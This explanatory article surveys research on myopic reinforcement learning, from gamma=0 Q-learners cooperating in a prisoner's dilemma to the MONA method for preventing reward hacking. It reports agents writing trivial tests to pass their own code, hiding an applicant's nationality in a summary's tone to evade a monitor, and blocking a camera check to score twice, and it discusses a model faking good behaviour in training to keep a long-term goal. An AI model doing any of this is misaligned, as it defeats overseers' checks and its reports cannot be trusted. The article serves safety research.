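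In a larger set of 30 runs, which includes those five, 10 ended in cooperation. Some runs of 50,000 steps, instead of the usual 3,000, still showed cooperation. But the result also depended on how Krueger and colleagues initialised the agent. They gave it one artificial memory of a defection that had earned −0.5, and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without an initialisation of this kind, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment proves that a learner with γ = 0 can settle on the far-sighted action, but it gives little evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

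### Where the cooperation comes from

Krueger and colleagues explain the result by a correlation between successive actions. If an agent mostly repeats its previous action, the rewards averaged for cooperating are mainly 0s and those averaged for defecting are mainly −0.5s, even though defecting earns 0.5 more in both rows of the table.

This can't happen while the policy stays fixed. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p on every step. It doesn't know its last action, so that action has no influence on the current one, and the average rewards are

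defect: 0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5

cooperate: 0 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = p − 1

Defecting is worth 0.5 more than cooperating for every p. If cooperating is the greedy choice and one action in ten is random, p is 0.95. With enough data from that policy alone, the estimates would be 0.45 for defecting and −0.05 for cooperating, and the agent would switch to defecting.

In the runs where the agent learned to defect, p was 0.05, so the formulas give −0.45 for defecting and −0.95 for cooperating. The reported estimates were about −0.45 and −0.92. In the runs where the agent kept cooperating, both estimates stayed around −0.07, which is about right for cooperating but half a point too low for defecting.

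That error must come from data gathered while the policy was changing. Whenever the estimate for defecting rises above the estimate for cooperating, the agent starts to defect. The first defection earns 0.5, but the next ones earn −0.5 each and pull the average down until cooperating has the higher estimate again. Later, occasional random defections earn 0.5 each and slowly push the estimate for defecting back up.

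The numbers fit this account. The average reward per step is 1/L − 0.5 over a run of L defections and −1/M over a run of M cooperations. Both averages equal −0.07 when the runs last about 2.3 defections and 14 cooperations. The agent would then cooperate on 86% of steps, which is within the observed range.

So the agent never gave any weight to later reward. It misjudged an immediate reward, and the mistake happened to favour the far-sighted action. Overestimation from taking a maximum did not cause the mistake, because the target contains no maximum when γ is 0. Showing the agent its last action would correct this, because each of the four rewards in the table is fixed. A single visit to each would give exact values, and defecting is better in both rows.

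### Would a deep Q-network do the same?

The same kind of mistake can occur between two separate learners. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analysed simple Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The learners have no memory of past play, so they can't learn to reward or punish, but they still cooperate much of the time, in irregular cycles. When one starts to defect, the other soon follows, and both learners' estimates for defecting fall. Neither tries cooperation often enough to update its old, favourable estimate, so both return to cooperating. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycles disappear if a learner updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

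In economists' simulated markets, Q-learning agents that set prices often end up charging more than they would under competition. A common explanation is that each agent has learned to punish a rival's price cut, which would make keeping prices high a far-sighted choice. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices and the apparent punishment with agents that store values in tables. They then stopped the learning and examined the finished policies. The punishment deterred only a price cut that no optimising rival would choose. High prices persisted because the agents never tried the profitable cuts, so behaviour that looks patient is poor evidence that an agent values the future.

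*By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) finds that deep Q-networks also reach such prices, even with restricted information about their competitors' prices. But this result doesn't show what γ does, because high prices could come from giving weight to future profits or from estimating present profits poorly.

The γ = 0 experiment used two running averages and no neural network. A deep Q-network could plausibly make the same mistake if its input left out something its earlier actions had changed. Its replay memory also mixes data from many successive policies. But the memory eventually discards old data, and the network's four input frames often show what it has just done. It would take an experiment to find out which matters more.

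### Selection among learners

A short discount also does not constrain a second process that chooses between learners. Krueger and colleagues studied *population-based training*, which trains many agents in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate.

Each agent played the same prisoner's dilemma and had one adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. The agents learned with γ = 0, using REINFORCE, a method that adjusts a policy directly. With REINFORCE alone, they almost always learned to defect. With population-based training added, they often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals.

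The selection compares rewards on the last step of an interval. When the interval lasts several steps, a steady cooperator is earning 0 by then and a steady defector −0.5, so the program copies the cooperator. Setting γ to 0 doesn't affect this comparison, because γ appears only in the update inside each agent.

Cooperation also appeared when the selection took place after every single step, which a longer time scale can't explain. Take five agents that all cooperate, as in an example from the paper, and let the program replace the worst with a copy of the best after each step:

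1. One agent switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the program copies it over a cooperator.
2. The first defector now earns −0.5 and the new one earns 0.5. The program copies the new one over the first, which leaves two defectors.
3. Both defectors earn −0.5, while the cooperators earn 0. Over the next few steps, the program replaces both with cooperators.

An agent's current policy is a good indication of what it did one step earlier, so selecting on immediate reward can favour agents that treated their successors well. To separate this effect from that of the longer time scale, Krueger and colleagues replaced selection with an outer REINFORCE learner that maximised total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

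Ordinary development includes weaker versions of this outer loop. Agent57's bandit chooses between policies by their undiscounted scores, and researchers tune γ by the total reward the trained agent collects. It is unclear whether such mild selection could make an otherwise short-sighted agent act for the long term.

### Swapping the environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to use that copy gets the benefit, so cooperation no longer helps a learner outperform its rivals.

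Swapping worked well in the prisoner's dilemma. With population-based training, cooperation fell to nearly the level of agents trained without it, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. All the Q-learners learned to defect, including those with the special starting point. Swapping stops a learner's last action from determining its reward, which removes the correlation that had misled the Q-learners.

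Context swapping didn't work in a simulation of news recommendation, where a small network predicted which of ten kinds of article a reader would click. Showing an article raised the reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw became more likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions improve faster, but also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the groups of readers become less alike, so a learner that moves between them faces a different task each time.

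### Goals that outlast the episode

The discount factor γ sets how much delayed rewards count in training, but it doesn't determine whether the trained agent pursues reward at all. *Open Problems with Myopia* therefore uses "reward" for what the training environment gives and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. It also distinguishes myopic training from myopic thinking, which the training may or may not produce. For example, an agent whose only aim is to avoid pressing the button won't press it, however short its horizon.

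The distinction hardly matters for Q-learning with a table, because the agent just takes the action with the highest value in the table. It can matter more for a large network, because many different internal computations give the right outputs on the training data but different outputs elsewhere.

Some researchers argue that training may favour computations that pursue goals beyond the episode, partly because such goals can be simpler. Suppose a system receives a reward each night for that day's sales. "Sell as much as possible" and "sell as much as possible before midnight" earn the same reward in training, but the first rule is simpler. Also, if a supervisor scores each action by its likely effect on the company next year, a system can score well by learning to predict that effect and choosing accordingly, even if γ is 0. Finally, a system that already had a long-term goal might behave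 well during training to keep that goal from being changed. It would then earn high immediate rewards, so a myopic update would do little to change it.

Critics reply that training only reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward. They argue that selecting the agents with the best sales over many days produces agents that repeat what used to sell well, which may look far-sighted even if the agents don't plan. Defenders of the first view answer that an agent with a model of the world can adapt to a change before it suffers from it, so selection should eventually favour planners. The critics doubt this for complicated tasks, because planning helps only if the agent's predictions and estimates are good enough. The prisoner's dilemma experiments fit the critics' description, since agents with a single adjustable number cooperated without planning. But those agents couldn't plan, so the experiments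 can't show what a more capable network would learn.

Even a capable agent that cares only about its present reward might leave the button alone. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives two arguments for this:

- The agent may expect its earlier and later selves to reason as it does. If all of them press the button, each typically gets 1 − 10 = −9. If none of them does, each gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about its predecessor's choice will therefore refrain.
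- The agent may not know which step it is on. Suppose that pressing the button costs 10 points to every agent after step 1,000. An agent that puts more than a 10% chance on being one of them expects to lose more than the 1 point it gains.

Both are thought experiments about agents that reason about their own situation. The first has the same structure as population-based training with selection after every step, where the current policy was evidence of the previous action. In that training, however, the program's selection produced the effect without any agent reasoning.

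### Far-sighted rewards for a short-sighted learner

A strictly myopic agent is of little use when rewards arrive late. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the learner myopic and putting the foresight into its reward. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer judges how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and the agent takes the action with the highest sum

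immediate reward + approval

In the three-state game, an approval of 10 for digging in A is enough to make an agent with γ = 0 dig there. This is Cheng and colleagues' heuristic method with the training discount set to 0, so a perfect approval again leads to a best policy. Farquhar and colleagues, however, use it for a different purpose.

Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer wouldn't want. Some hacks take several steps, such as disabling a check first and exploiting its absence later. Ordinary training passes the later reward back to the first step, which reinforces the preparation. Under MONA, the reward for the preparation depends only on what the overseer thinks of it at the time. They prove that the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, although it still has an incentive to influence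 the overseer's current approval.

They tested this in three settings, each time comparing MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write one trivial test ten times and then code that passed it without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards but didn't pass the reward for the code back to the test-writing step. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward, but its code did better on tests it hadn't written. To leave room for improvement, the experimenters had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

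In the second experiment, a language model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from its summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The correct answers in this artificial dataset always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model scored higher by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries, while the MONA model scored about 0.4. When the experimenters changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's reward fell sharply and the MONA model's hardly changed.

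The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Farquhar and colleagues updated a table of values in rounds, as in the three-state game, and changed the horizon by changing the number of rounds. With good approval, a horizon of one step gave the intended behaviour, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

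They also trained neural networks on this task with PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the released data:

| | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

In a separate run, MONA training started from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent stopped blocking it. MONA can therefore work even when the agent has already learned the hack.

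According to Heath, the published settings for these networks had γ = 1. The program made them short-sighted by cutting their experience into one-step episodes, so each update included only one reward and γ had nothing to multiply. A learner can therefore be short-sighted without a short discount. None of the three settings involved a deep Q-network.

Myopic training stopped protecting against hacking when approval depended on outcomes. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the approval was the reward for that decision. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality in its tone again, because the later outcome was now part of its immediate reward.

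MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes one step, such as code that recognises the test inputs and returns the stored answers. An agent trained with it won't find a good plan if the overseer can't appreciate that plan in advance. MONA removes an incentive to hack but doesn't rule out hacking. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, citing Richard Ngo, that a model with a character of its own might pursue hacks that its training doesn't encourage. They don't recommend the method for present systems.

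An agent with a very short horizon can also reach a good total by luck, as happened at the fork where the preference flipped twice. Farquhar and colleagues point out that an agent could complete the first half of a hack by similar luck, because that half happens to bring an immediate reward, and then need only a short horizon to finish it.

In the original Camera Dropbox experiments, the approval came from a policy that already did the task perfectly. Heath replaced that policy with a learned predictor of good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent did no hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low rate may just reflect too little training. An agent that seldom completes the task has little chance to hack it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval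 is safe.
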